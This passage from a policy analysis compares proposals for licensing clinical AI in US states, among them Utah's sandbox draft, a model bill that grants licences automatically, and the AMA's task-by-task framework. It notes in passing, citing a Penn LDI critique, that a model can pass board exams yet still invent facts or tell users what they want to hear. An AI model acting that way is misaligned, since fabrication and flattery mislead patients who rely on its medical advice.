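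A shared model bill could also reduce differences between states. Brian Anderson of the Coalition for Health AI told Tanner that companies facing 50 sets of rules may decide smaller states are "not worth it". Utah is a smaller state. The American Legislative Exchange Council's (ALEC) draft *Clinical AI Services Act* would create the same type of provider, but it becomes official policy only if the group's board approves it.

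Shared wording wouldn't necessarily be stricter. An Iowa Legislature bill based on the same idea defines "advisory AI" without requiring a clinician to be involved. The definition includes a system that makes suggestions "directly to a user", who then decides what to do.

The model bill's main weakness is that a company could get a licence automatically after 90 days, and that licence would be hard to limit. Any rule that materially restricts what AI providers may do would need approval from two-thirds of an advisory board appointed by the governor. No other licensing board could restrict reliance on an AI provider's service, so the doctors who asked Utah to suspend Doctronic's pilot would have even less influence than they have now.

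Someone would also have to measure whether the AI performs as well as a prudent human. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, published a critique arguing that licensing would first require common standards of competence and a central authority to apply them. The critique rejected board-style exams as a test of competence because a model can do well on them and still invent facts or tell users what they want to hear.

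The American Medical Association's principle is that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". Its framework uses the word "licensure" for AI, but a footnote defines this as permission "to operate in a defined clinical capacity, not licensure to practice medicine".

A good reason to permit AI tasks one at a time is that patients are then exposed only to work that someone has tested. A medical licence covers many tasks because a doctor's training does, and a doctor can usually recognise an unfamiliar problem and ask for help. Good results from an AI that renews statins are little evidence of how well it would manage asthma.

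The association has an interest in the outcome because it represents doctors who could lose work to AI. The model bill's drafters similarly insist that oversight must not protect "the economic interests of traditional healthcare professions". Bihorac answers in Nonalgorithmic that the bill's damages cap and insurance mandates plainly serve AI companies. Both criticisms are fair, but neither shows which system would be safer for patients.

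The case for Utah's draft is that the state can watch an unsupervised system closely and stop it quickly, while patients still get access to it. Omaar defends the sandbox on similar grounds in *Utah Shows How States Should Regulate AI in Healthcare*, arguing that "avoiding AI is not the same as making it safe". The draft would also stop companies from counting spot checks or rushed approvals as human review.

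The draft lacks a next step for a pilot that succeeds. The association's approach could provide one. If August AI renewed blood pressure medicines safely for three years, and outside evidence confirmed it, Utah could give the company lasting permission for that task and require a new trial for anything else.
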